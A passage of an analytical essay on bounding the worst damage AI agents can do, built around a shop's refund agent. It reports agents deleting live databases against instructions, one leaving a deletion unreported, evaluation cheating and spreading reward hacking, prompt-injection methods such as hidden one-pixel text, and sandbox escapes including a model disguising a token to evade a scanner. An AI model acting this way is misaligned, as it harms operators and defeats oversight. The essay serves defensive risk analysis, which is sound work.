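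This is about as strong as evidence for premise 1 gets, because the experts running the agent were looking for trouble and still didn't anticipate the failure. Recorded use also supports the premise. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent disabled a monitor or erased its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases.

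The premise needs some care, because an operator may be able to foresee the kind of failure without foreseeing the particular route. Jha and colleagues drew up their 13 categories from runs with GPT-5, and the final evaluation, which included other companies' models, turned up nothing that needed a fourteenth. The shop's owner can expect an agent to look for ways round an obstacle but can't list them all.

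No one should expect the 65% rate in daily use, because Jha and colleagues caused the errors deliberately. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors involved a missing web page, a fault that led to serious behaviour particularly often. When a page loaded but lacked the details the agent needed, 72 GPT-5 runs produced only four serious behaviours. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, reran two of the scenarios without defences and also found a large difference between faults, with unsafe behaviour in 83.3% of runs with a missing page but only 11.1% of runs with a rate limit. Most of the agents also had free use of the computer's files and command line, which the shop's agent wouldn't have. Jha and colleagues also counted some actions that a keen new employee might take, such as emailing a website's owner to ask for a missing file.

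The difference between the runs with and without errors is still enormous, and the shop's test would miss it if the order database worked perfectly while the agent went through its 3,000 old requests. The owner would have learned almost nothing about what the agent does when the database is down. It might look for the order in another customer's account. An outage also affects every request that arrives while it lasts, so failures that never appeared in the test could all come in one hour.

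Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail, and most of the models they tested did nearly as well as before. The two results are compatible because they measure robustness to faults as the share of its normal success rate that an agent keeps. An agent that completes the task by getting around a broken permission would score well. The shop can at least fix this part of its test by causing some faults itself and reading what the agent did, as well as checking whether the customer got the right refund.

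### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The cars had passed properly run tests for years. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating, because they too would have measured only how the cars behaved during a test.

Language models, too, can often tell when they are being tested, though nobody designed them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. There is some evidence that recognizing a test changes what a model does. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had altered what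 models wrote about being tested in their reasoning, and found that awareness of a test made covert rule-breaking less common.

A difference between testing and use is a worse problem for the rule of three than a small sample. Increasing the number of tests, n, lowers the bound of 3/n towards zero, but the bound applies only to the failure rate during tests, and the rate in use could still be anything.

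The problem is less serious for the shop than for a developer testing whether a model would sabotage its work. An agent that misses forged receipts because it can't read them properly will miss them whether or not it suspects a test. The owner can also run the agent on today's requests as they arrive, hold back its payments, and have a person make the real ones. The agent then has little to recognise as a test apart from the held payments. The developer would find it much harder to stage a convincing opportunity for sabotage, and can't reasonably offer a real one.

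Models can also pass tests by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. If the shop's test counts a request as clean whenever the refund amount matches the old record, an agent that can read the old records can pass by copying the amount.

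### Many copies of one model

Suppose 1,000 shops use agents built on the same model, and each agent has a refund limit of $5,000 a day and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one shop loses $5,000 on a typical day. If instead whatever makes one agent fail makes all of them fail, the shops lose nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $5 million between them on the other day. The average daily loss is $5,000 in both cases, and no single shop is worse off. The difference matters to a payment company or an insurer, which has to cover the $5 million at once.

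Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault makes many copies or safeguards fail together. Copies of a model are especially prone to it because they have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. A faulty update, or an email with planted instructions that happen to work, could reach every shop in an afternoon. This risk also weakens the evidence from use, since a month without incidents at 1,000 shops does not amount to 1,000 separate tests of an attack that nobody has tried yet.

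Having a second copy of the same model check an agent's decisions may add little protection, because both copies can make the same mistakes. Suppose a shop's agent misses 1 forged receipt in 100, and so does the copy that checks it. If their errors were independent, only 1 forgery in 10,000 would get past both. But they are the same model looking at the same receipt, so the real figure could be close to 1 in 100. Using a different company's model should help, though perhaps less than the shop's owner expects. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

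Agents that work together can also pass on bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could reward hack, meaning cheat to get past an automated check on their work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

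This is contagion. Unlike in common-cause failure, the behaviour spreads from one agent to the next, so separating the agents should stop it. Contagion is just as much of a problem for anyone relying on tests, because a rate of 2% measured on one agent alone would be correct but would stop applying once that agent worked with other agents.

### What a bad score is worth

Test results still matter, because tests are much better at showing that an agent is bad than at showing that it is good. Suppose the shop spends $45 to test an agent on 100 requests. If the agent makes a harmful mistake on 1 request in 20, the chance that it gets through the test without one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

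Models do differ this much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public safety-test record launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The range across all 20 models is wider. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the benchmark's 25 scenarios, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

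Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is a reason for an owner choosing between these models to give it little or no authority, whatever limits are placed on it. The score would count against it unless its behavior in the shop were drastically different from its behavior in the test.

The scores are less helpful for comparing models at the top of the table. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might be nearly as good as the leader or about as bad as Gemini 4 Neon. The other difficulties also apply. A model that recognised the scenarios as tests could have behaved better in them than it would at work. Gray Swan does keep its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which at least makes it harder for a model to have learned the answers.

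Bad scores can be wrong too. Nearly half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench had errors such as incorrect answer keys or ambiguous instructions, and agents' accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. Before rejecting an agent, the owner should read some of its failures to check whether the test was at fault. This is usually quick, and a failure gives the owner something specific to examine, unlike 3,000 requests with no visible problems.

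Premise 2 was that tests cannot show harmful failures to be rare enough for high-stakes authority. Whether that is true depends on how much money one failure can lose. Suppose the shop's own software caps each refund at $300. The 3,000 clean requests indicate at most about one harmful failure a day, so the expected loss is at most about $300 a day. A shop that pays out $2,000 a day in refunds could probably accept that, so for this kind of authority the premise is false and a cheap test is enough. If one failure could empty the account, the same test result would be consistent with an expected loss of up to the whole $2 million a day, and no test the shop could afford would reduce that to an acceptable level. In that case the premise is true, and it would be true even if the agent faced no attackers and never recognised a test.

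The $300 cap on each refund protects only against failures that happen one at a time. If a single planted paragraph works on every request, or an outage causes the agent to wrongly issue a refund for all of them, 1,000 refunds of $300 would total $300,000 by evening. The test of 3,000 requests doesn't protect against this either, but a limit on total refunds per day does.

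## Working out the worst damage an agent could do

A daily limit on refunds covers only refunds, so the owner has to find out what other harm the agent could do. Premise 3 is that an operator can work this out beforehand from the agent's permissions.

### A procedure for finding the worst case

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes three possible meanings of an agent's reach. The reachable surface is everything the agent has access to, including what it can read, what it can do and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible when the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. This last definition limits the analysis, which could otherwise include any harm that might eventually follow from a single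 email.

An operator can turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. List every tool and credential the agent has, and every credential it could find, for instance in files on the same computer.
2. Trace what each one can reach, including other agents that act on this agent's requests.
3. For each kind of action, write down the largest single action, how many the agent could take in an hour, and how long it would be before someone stopped it.
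4. Mark whatever nobody could undo.
5. Go through the permissions again in combination.

None of these steps depends on how good the model is. The second half of step 1 is the easiest part to skip, because operators tend to think about the tools they meant to provide. Step 2 can also lead further than expected. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A list of the support agent's own tools would not have included refunds.

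For direct losses of money, step 3 is to calculate the most the agent can pay out, which is the smaller of B and s × r × t. Here B is the account balance, s is the largest single payment, r is the number of payments an hour, and t is the number of hours until someone stops the agent.

Suppose the shop's agent can issue one refund a second, since it handles many conversations at once. In the 24 hours between checks, it could make about $3.5 million of refunds at $40 each, more than the $2 million in the account. The account would be empty in just under 14 hours. (This assumes that the shop has 50,000 past orders to refund. If it has fewer, they set the limit instead.)

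A $100 cap on each refund doesn't reduce the worst direct loss of $2 million, because the agent could still empty the account with 20,000 refunds in under six hours. Adding a cap of $5,000 a day cuts that loss to $5,000, and the agent will rarely reach it. The $100 cap makes customers who are owed more wait for a person, but it guards against ordinary mistakes, such as refunding a $300 order that arrived safely.

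The loss can be double the $5,000 figure if the cap resets at midnight and the owner checks at 9 a.m. An agent that goes wrong just after a check can pay out $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 before the next check. Applying the cap to refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this. Damage can also continue after the owner notices a problem. OpenAI points out that ending an agent's task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

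Slow failures can cost more than fast ones. The owner would notice $5,000 of refunds in a day, because the usual total is $2,000. An extra $500 a day might pass for normal variation, and after six months the shop would have lost about $90,000, eighteen times the supposed worst case. The daily check can't limit this kind of loss, so someone has to review a sample of individual refunds every week or two to see whether customers were owed the money.

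### What the caps miss

The agent also reads orders, which contain customers' names, addresses and purchases. If it can look up any order, at one a second, it could read the records of 60,000 customers in under 17 hours. No money would move, so the daily check of the account would not detect this. The owner might first hear of a leak from a customer months later.

Nobody can undo a leak, either. OpenAI considers a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply doesn't change what it has already read, or stop the information from leaving by another permitted route. The shop would do better to change the lookup tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders. A hijacked conversation could then expose only that customer's records, however large the database is.

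The amount an agent spends can understate the harm it does. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices sees that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An owner who wrote down only "payments up to $500" would have missed the risk of an unrequested contract.

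It is hard to put leaks, contracts and lost money on one scale. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, suggests scoring each resource from 0 to 1:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope here means how many people or systems a failure would affect. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a customer's personal record 0.72, sending an outside email 0.78 and a live database 0.88. These scores are reasonable for deciding what to look at first. They can't show the shop's owner whether a loss is tolerable, because nobody knows whether the business would survive a loss scored at 0.72. They also treat each resource separately, although access to a customer's record and the ability to send outside email are much more dangerous together.

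### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

An agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the external communication gets the private data out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing.

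External communication is the one people overlook. An agent that can load images from the web can leak a password by requesting an image from an attacker's server with the password in the address, which the server records. A single tool can also supply the whole combination. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish the results in a proposed change.

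The shop's agent also has the trifecta, even though it has only a couple of tools. It reads customers' messages, looks up order records, and replies to customers. None of these abilities would have worried the owner on its own.

Stealing a refund doesn't require any private data, so it falls outside Willison's trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, covers more cases. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of the three in any session until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does.

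An agent can sometimes use all three safely if it doesn't use them all at once. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the web with no access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to them. Text planted on a web page could still mislead the agent, but it couldn't send private data out.

The shop's agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule somebody would have to approve its refunds. The shop could manage that at 50 a day. The $5,000 cap wouldn't satisfy the rule, because it limits the total without checking whether any refund is right. But the rule doesn't depend on the amounts involved. An agent that can hand out $1 vouchers has the same three properties as one that can empty the account, so the rule helps an owner spot a dangerous combination but not work out how much it could cost.

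An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe, although the diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe". For example, if an agent reads strangers' messages and can post on the shop's public page, a stranger could get it to post a scam even though it has no private data. Meta itself is more careful, and says that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and is no substitute for least privilege.

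Other dangerous combinations depend on the business. An agent with 32 tools has 496 possible pairs and 4,960 sets of three. Muruaga reduces the number to consider by grouping tools into kinds of action, such as reading, writing, deleting and sending outside. In one set of simulated office tasks, 32 tools fell into eight kinds, which form only 28 pairs. Muruaga then worked backwards from the outcomes to prevent, and forbade seven pairs and eight longer sequences. Software outside the model records what the agent has done in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

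Muruaga proves that this works if every bad outcome needs at least one forbidden pair, the list stays fixed during the session, and the software handles requests one at a time. The first condition is the most difficult to meet, because an analyst can check the list only against the outcomes they thought of. In a test on 544 data-stealing attacks from a public collection, the full list stopped every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair.

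### When agents hand work to other agents

Many agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. If each helper brought its own permissions, the operator would have to redo the analysis every time one agent called another. The main result in *Bounded Agents* is that delegation need not widen the blast radius if software outside the models controls what each helper receives.

In Muruaga's scheme, a helper can use only the resources, kinds of action and classes of data that both its role and the agent above it allow. Forbidden combinations carry over, and a helper can add to them but not remove any. Each agent also has a budget for damage. For the agent at step i of a chain, Muruaga defines the blast radius as

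BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − used(i)}

R(i) is the set of resources agent i may touch, and blast(r) is resource r's score from 0 to 1. The blast radius, BR(i), is the set of permitted resources whose scores fit within the remaining budget. The theorem is that BR(i) is always contained in BR(i − 1), which means an agent could already reach everything that a helper it calls can reach. This holds because R(i) never grows from one agent to the next, and neither does the remaining budget. The ceiling never rises, and the amount used never falls because each helper inherits what the agents above it have already used.

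Under Muruaga's scheme, helpers inherit the amount already used. If the shop's agent has refunded $3,000 of its $5,000 and passes some lost-parcel cases to a helper, the helper can refund at most $2,000. If helpers started from zero instead, the agent could get another $5,000 each time it called a new one.

Under the theorem, the blast radius can stay the same at every step, so a long chain isn't necessarily safer than a short one. Muruaga's default settings do shrink it, by lowering the ceiling to 70% at each handover, which leaves about a third after three handovers. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the software doing the accounting, and that a resource has the same score for every agent. It applies only to a single chain. If the shop's agent calls ten helpers at once and each inherits the same $2,000, the theorem holds for each one, but together they could refund $20,000.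 To prevent this, the refunds from all ten have to be counted together.

Muruaga tested the whole scheme by assuming the model had already failed. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the test software let the agent take one legitimate step and then inserted the attacker's action. The scheme cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. For destructive attacks, the rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The four destructive attacks that still worked deleted files, because the list of forbidden combinations didn't include reading and then deleting. The scheme also lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved some actions and by 13.9 points when nobody did.

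The scheme doesn't check the details of a permitted action. In the collection that includes the 544 data-stealing attacks, 60.4% of the attacks that did harm directly still got through, because a single permitted action was enough to do the harm. A refund of the wrong amount to the wrong customer is this kind of harm, so the shop would still need its caps.

### Two deleted databases

A well-known accident shows the kind of damage an operator could have worked out beforehand. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a freeze meant to prevent any changes, and the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval.

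To foresee this, Lemkin only needed to know that Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in a post that PulseAugur excerpts. An agent that could change test data could therefore delete the real data, and the freeze didn't remove that ability. Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so according to SaaStr, all work with the agent took place where destructive actions were possible.

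The analysis would have shown that the data could be recovered. Lemkin got it back with a rollback, although the agent had said that wouldn't work. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. An operator filling in step 4 should check the documentation or test a rollback rather than ask the agent. Replit has since separated the two databases, and for most apps its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy.

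The second accident would have been harder to foresee. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies to run their bookings. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate testing environment. The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send one request, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

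Futurism cautions that this account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, which may not be how the model reached its decision. Railway also describes the request, so the request is not in doubt. Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, that this one had access to the whole account, and that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose.

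If PocketOS had listed only the tools it meant the agent to have, it would have concluded that the worst case was a broken test environment. To find the danger, it would have had to search the agent's files for credentials and then check everything the token could do, not just its intended use. These routine checks require no knowledge of language models. They would have revealed the danger even though nobody was likely to predict that an agent would delete a volume to fix a mismatched credential.

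Working out what PocketOS could undo would have been much harder. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion requests sent by software took effect immediately. An owner who tested this by deleting a volume on the website would have expected to have two days to undo a deletion. Crane believed the backups had been deleted too, because they were stored on the same volume, and restored a three-month-old copy. Railway, which keeps its own copies off-site, later recovered everything. It now also delays deletions by software for 48 hours.

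So PocketOS could easily have overestimated the permanent loss and underestimated the temporary one. On Saturday, the morning after the deletion, people turned up to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Recovering the database later didn't undo any of that. For some businesses, step 4 should include how long they can manage without the data, as well as whether they can get it back.

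A backup is only useful here if the same failure can't destroy it, which was also true before AI agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted a $124 billion fund's systems. Copying the data to another Google region didn't protect it, but a backup with a different company did.

Meta's rule probably wouldn't have prevented either accident. Neither account mentions an attacker or planted text, so the agents seem to have had only the second and third properties, and the rule allows that combination.

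The dangerous token is easy to find in hindsight. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment, and that agents may chain tools together in ways nobody anticipated. This is a fair warning about predicting what an agent will do, but a weaker objection to working out what it could do, because each step in an unexpected sequence still needs a credential. Agents that bypass their permissions altogether are a separate problem. The main difficulty is that the worst damage also depends on how other companies' systems work, such as how Railway handled deletions, and those companies can change their systems without telling anyone.

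### When the worst case is too vague or too large

Premise 3 holds up fairly well for agents that would cause damage through a few known systems, but less well for those that would cause it through people.

Suppose the shop sets up a second agent that can only read product manuals and answer customers' questions. It can't make payments or change or delete anything, and it has no private data. A customer with one of the faulty kettles asks whether it is safe to use. The agent says yes, and the kettle starts a fire.

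The procedure would have found almost no damage that this agent could do. OpenAI's maximum completed effect stops at the next independent decision, and the customer decided to switch the kettle on. But the customer had no way to check the agent's answer, so that decision was hardly independent. If the analyst attributes the decision to the agent, the worst case becomes the worst thing anyone might do on the agent's advice, which is too vague to limit. An agent that advises on kettles and one that advises a hospital on drug doses could both get somebody killed. They differ in how often a wrong answer would hurt someone and how often their answers are wrong, and the second of these is measured reliability. The shop can still reduce the risk a little, for instance by having ordinary software show the recall notice whenever a customer mentions that model of kettle.

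For an agent with a full browser, the worst case is clear but too large to accept. The damage can spread beyond the accounts where the user is logged in, because an attacker who can read the user's email can reset the user's password on most websites. In one of Willison's sample attacks, the attacker tells an email assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them. Such instructions can be almost invisible. Willison also reports an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which researchers hid text in one-pixel type in an online guide. The text could make the agent collect passwords and code, then use its browser to send them to a malicious site.

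For most people, the worst case is therefore the loss of nearly everything they own or keep private online. That is true of any browser agent with this much access, however reliable it is, so the worst case can't help anyone choose between two of them. Taken literally, the argument for assuming failure would rule out both. The analysis is more useful for deciding how to limit an agent's access. The research assistant in Meta's example runs in an isolated browser with no saved logins. Someone who also wanted it to book flights could add one airline account and a prepaid card holding $600. The worst case would then be the loss of about $600, a ruined trip and the loss of whatever data the airline has on file.

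Large numbers of small agents pose a different problem, because there may be nobody in a position to calculate the worst damage they could do together. An energy company might give a million homes an agent that can only turn a 3-kilowatt water heater on or off. The worst each agent can do to its household is cause a cold shower or a slightly higher bill. But if a faulty update turns on every heater at once, demand jumps by 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and a region could lose power. The damage from this common-cause failure is far greater than a million small losses added together. Ten thousand heaters would add only 30 megawatts, which would barely affect a large grid.

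An analysis of one home's permissions would not reveal this. The energy company could find it because it knows how many agents there are and what each one controls. But if the agents belonged to thousands of unrelated businesses and shared only a model, the model's developer might know how many copies were running but not what they were allowed to do, and each business would know only about its own agents. Companies that share a hosting provider already have this problem. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on May 20, 2026, which took Railway offline. A Railway customer could have traced every token it had without learning that this might happen.

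## Whether the limits hold when the agent is capable

An operator who has traced every token knows what an agent is permitted to do. The agent can do no more than that if it can't get past its limits. Under Premise 4, it can't, whatever goes wrong inside the model. How believable this is depends on what enforces the limits.

### What enforces the limit

The easiest way for the shop to cap refunds at $5,000 a day is to put the limit in the agent's instructions. The limit then holds only if the model retains the rule all day, keeps a correct running total, and gives the rule priority over everything else in its input. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where a model broke an instruction with no attacker involved. OpenAI told a research model, built to work alone for very long periods, to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack,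 the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model posted them there. OpenAI also found that its models' recall of instructions got worse during long tasks, though training improved it.

The owner could instead have another model check each refund before it goes through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Claude Code can also use a model to assess actions. The owner then has to trust the checking model to understand the request, to see enough of what led up to it, and to resist text written to fool it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that nobody has an exact specification of what such a model should allow, so nobody can prove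 that it will enforce the intended policy.

Reviewing an agent's steps one at a time can miss problems, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. After several failures with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of these, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines for no good reason. It didn't get in, presumably because its credentials didn't work there.

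When a credential doesn't work, ordinary software at the receiving end is enforcing the limit. The operating system, Stripe or the shop's own code can refuse a request in the same way. The owner has to trust the enforcing software and the person who configured it, and to assume that every route to the money passes through that software, but doesn't have to trust any model.

Ordinary software can still be easy to get around if it checks the wrong thing. OpenAI had a scanner that blocked the long-running model when it tried to use an access token to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the token and carried on, writing that it did this to get past the scanner. Cancelling the token at the service would have blocked access even with the token disguised.

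### A limit in the operating system

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) enforces the limit in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or use the network. Before a task starts, a person marks each listed file or folder "allow", "deny" or "no_egress". A model may suggest the marks, but the person makes the final choice. ContractWarden starts the task only if it has successfully installed and checked the marks, so the agent never runs without them.

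A program can read a file marked "no_egress", but it then loses network access. If the shop marks its customer list this way, an agent can read the list to count customers in each city, but the kernel then blocks it from sending anything over the network. If the agent copies the list to a new file and another program reads the copy, that program loses network access too. This keeps the agent from having all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

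After reading the file, the agent can't regain network access, even to send a harmless total. ContractWarden also has no list of approved destinations, so an agent that relies on a model hosted by another company could lose contact with that model.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. The rule of three should not be used to infer a failure rate below about 1 in 190 from these runs, because the kernel applies fixed rules and repeating a test mostly confirms what the first run showed. The danger is a property that nobody thought to test. The tests were also scripts, not a capable model trying to get around the limits.

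The slowdown from ContractWarden is modest. Jobs that did almost nothing but handle files took 11.96% to 12.89% longer in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and 35.79% to 61.54% longer on a physical machine. The physical machine was much faster to begin with, so the same extra work took up a larger share of its time. In a separate measurement, ContractWarden added less than a third of a second in total to a million rounds of opening, reading and closing a file. The slowdown would hardly be noticeable in an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model, although Cui and colleagues haven't yet measured realistic agent work.

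ContractWarden explicitly trusts the kernel, the privileged software that installs the marks, and the person's choices, and it requires that the agent not have administrator rights. It doesn't protect files that nobody listed, and it doesn't cover some channels between programs. At PocketOS, a "deny" mark on the file containing the Railway token would have stopped the coding agent from reading it, but only if somebody had known the token was there. ContractWarden couldn't cap the shop's refunds, because it controls files and network access, not amounts of money.

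### Agents that got past their limits in 2026

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the July breakout from OpenAI that reached Hugging Face involved thousands of agents, hundreds of which took part in the attack. In August, OpenAI announced stronger security and monitoring for its sandboxes, the closed-off environments where it tests unreleased models. But on September 20, an agent working on a search task escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

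The monitoring worked on September 20, but the automatic shutdown didn't. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A delay like this can invalidate a worst-case calculation. On the same timeline, if the shop's agent were making one $40 refund a second with no cap, it would pay out about $43,000 by the time someone acknowledged the alert and about $400,000 by the time someone stopped it.

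Anthropic has had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
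- getting around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

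Only the form submission would have shown up in a list of Claude's permissions, because anyone who can use a web page can usually submit a form on it. In the other three cases, Claude did something that a restriction was meant to prevent or that nobody had permitted. Such actions depend on flaws in other people's software, which an operator can't find by listing credentials.

Some evidence supports the narrower version of premise 4, that correctly built limits hold. In August, Anthropic reported on an automated review of transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems that it wasn't supposed to. Models did exploit mistakes in how people had configured the sandboxes, though none of these compromised outside systems. But an ordinary business will probably make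 more configuration mistakes than Anthropic does, and has fewer people looking for them.

The limits on the shop's refund agent are more likely to hold than those on most of the agents in these incidents, because it has no command line or browser. It can only fill in a few fields, such as an order number, and the shop's software does the rest. It has no tool for searching a computer for weaknesses. A badly written tool could still let it past its limits, for instance if the shop's software ran whatever the model wrote as a database command. But a programmer can check two or three short tools for mistakes like that in a day, and nobody could check everything a browser can reach.

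### Why a better model may need a tighter limit

If an agent can gain permissions that nobody gave it, the worst case computed from its granted permissions is no longer a true bound. Whether it can gain them depends on its capability. This is a problem for the argument for assuming failure, which was attractive because the owner could set a limit without knowing anything about the model.

Suppose the shop's old model goes badly wrong on 1 day in 1,000. When it does, it has a 1% chance of getting past the $5,000 cap and emptying the $2 million account. The expected loss on a bad day is

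0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $24,950

or about $25 a day on average. A newer model goes wrong on only 1 day in 10,000, but has a 50% chance of getting past the cap when it does. Its expected loss on a bad day is just over $1 million, which averages about $100 a day. The newer model is ten times as reliable and costs four times as much in expected losses. With these figures, it is the worse choice whenever its chance of beating the cap is above about 12%.

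Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent, but persistence can raise both an agent's reliability and its chance of getting past a limit. OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the sandbox's restrictions. The long-running model kept trying, and spent an hour looking for a weakness so that it could post its benchmark results on GitHub. It found one. In most reliability tests, an agent that gives up fails the task, so persistence improves its score. The owner would see the better score but not the greater chance of the agent getting past a limit.

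The shop could make the limit harder to bypass without lowering it. It could pay refunds from a separate account that holds only $5,000, and keep the credentials for the main account on a system that the agent's software can't reach. An agent that got past the cap in the shop's code could then take only what was in the refund account. The newer model's expected loss would fall to at most 50 cents a day, and the owner wouldn't have to approve any more refunds than before.

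Capability evaluations are therefore useful even to an owner who refuses to let good scores earn an agent authority, because they can show whether an agent might be able to break the limit. For example, in *Path to Astra*, from September, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, which meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

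A low score could support an inability argument, which holds that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question, but only if the test gave the model a fair chance. If OpenAI had stopped its long-running model after ten minutes, the model would have seemed unable to get out of the sandbox.

### Attacking the limits on purpose

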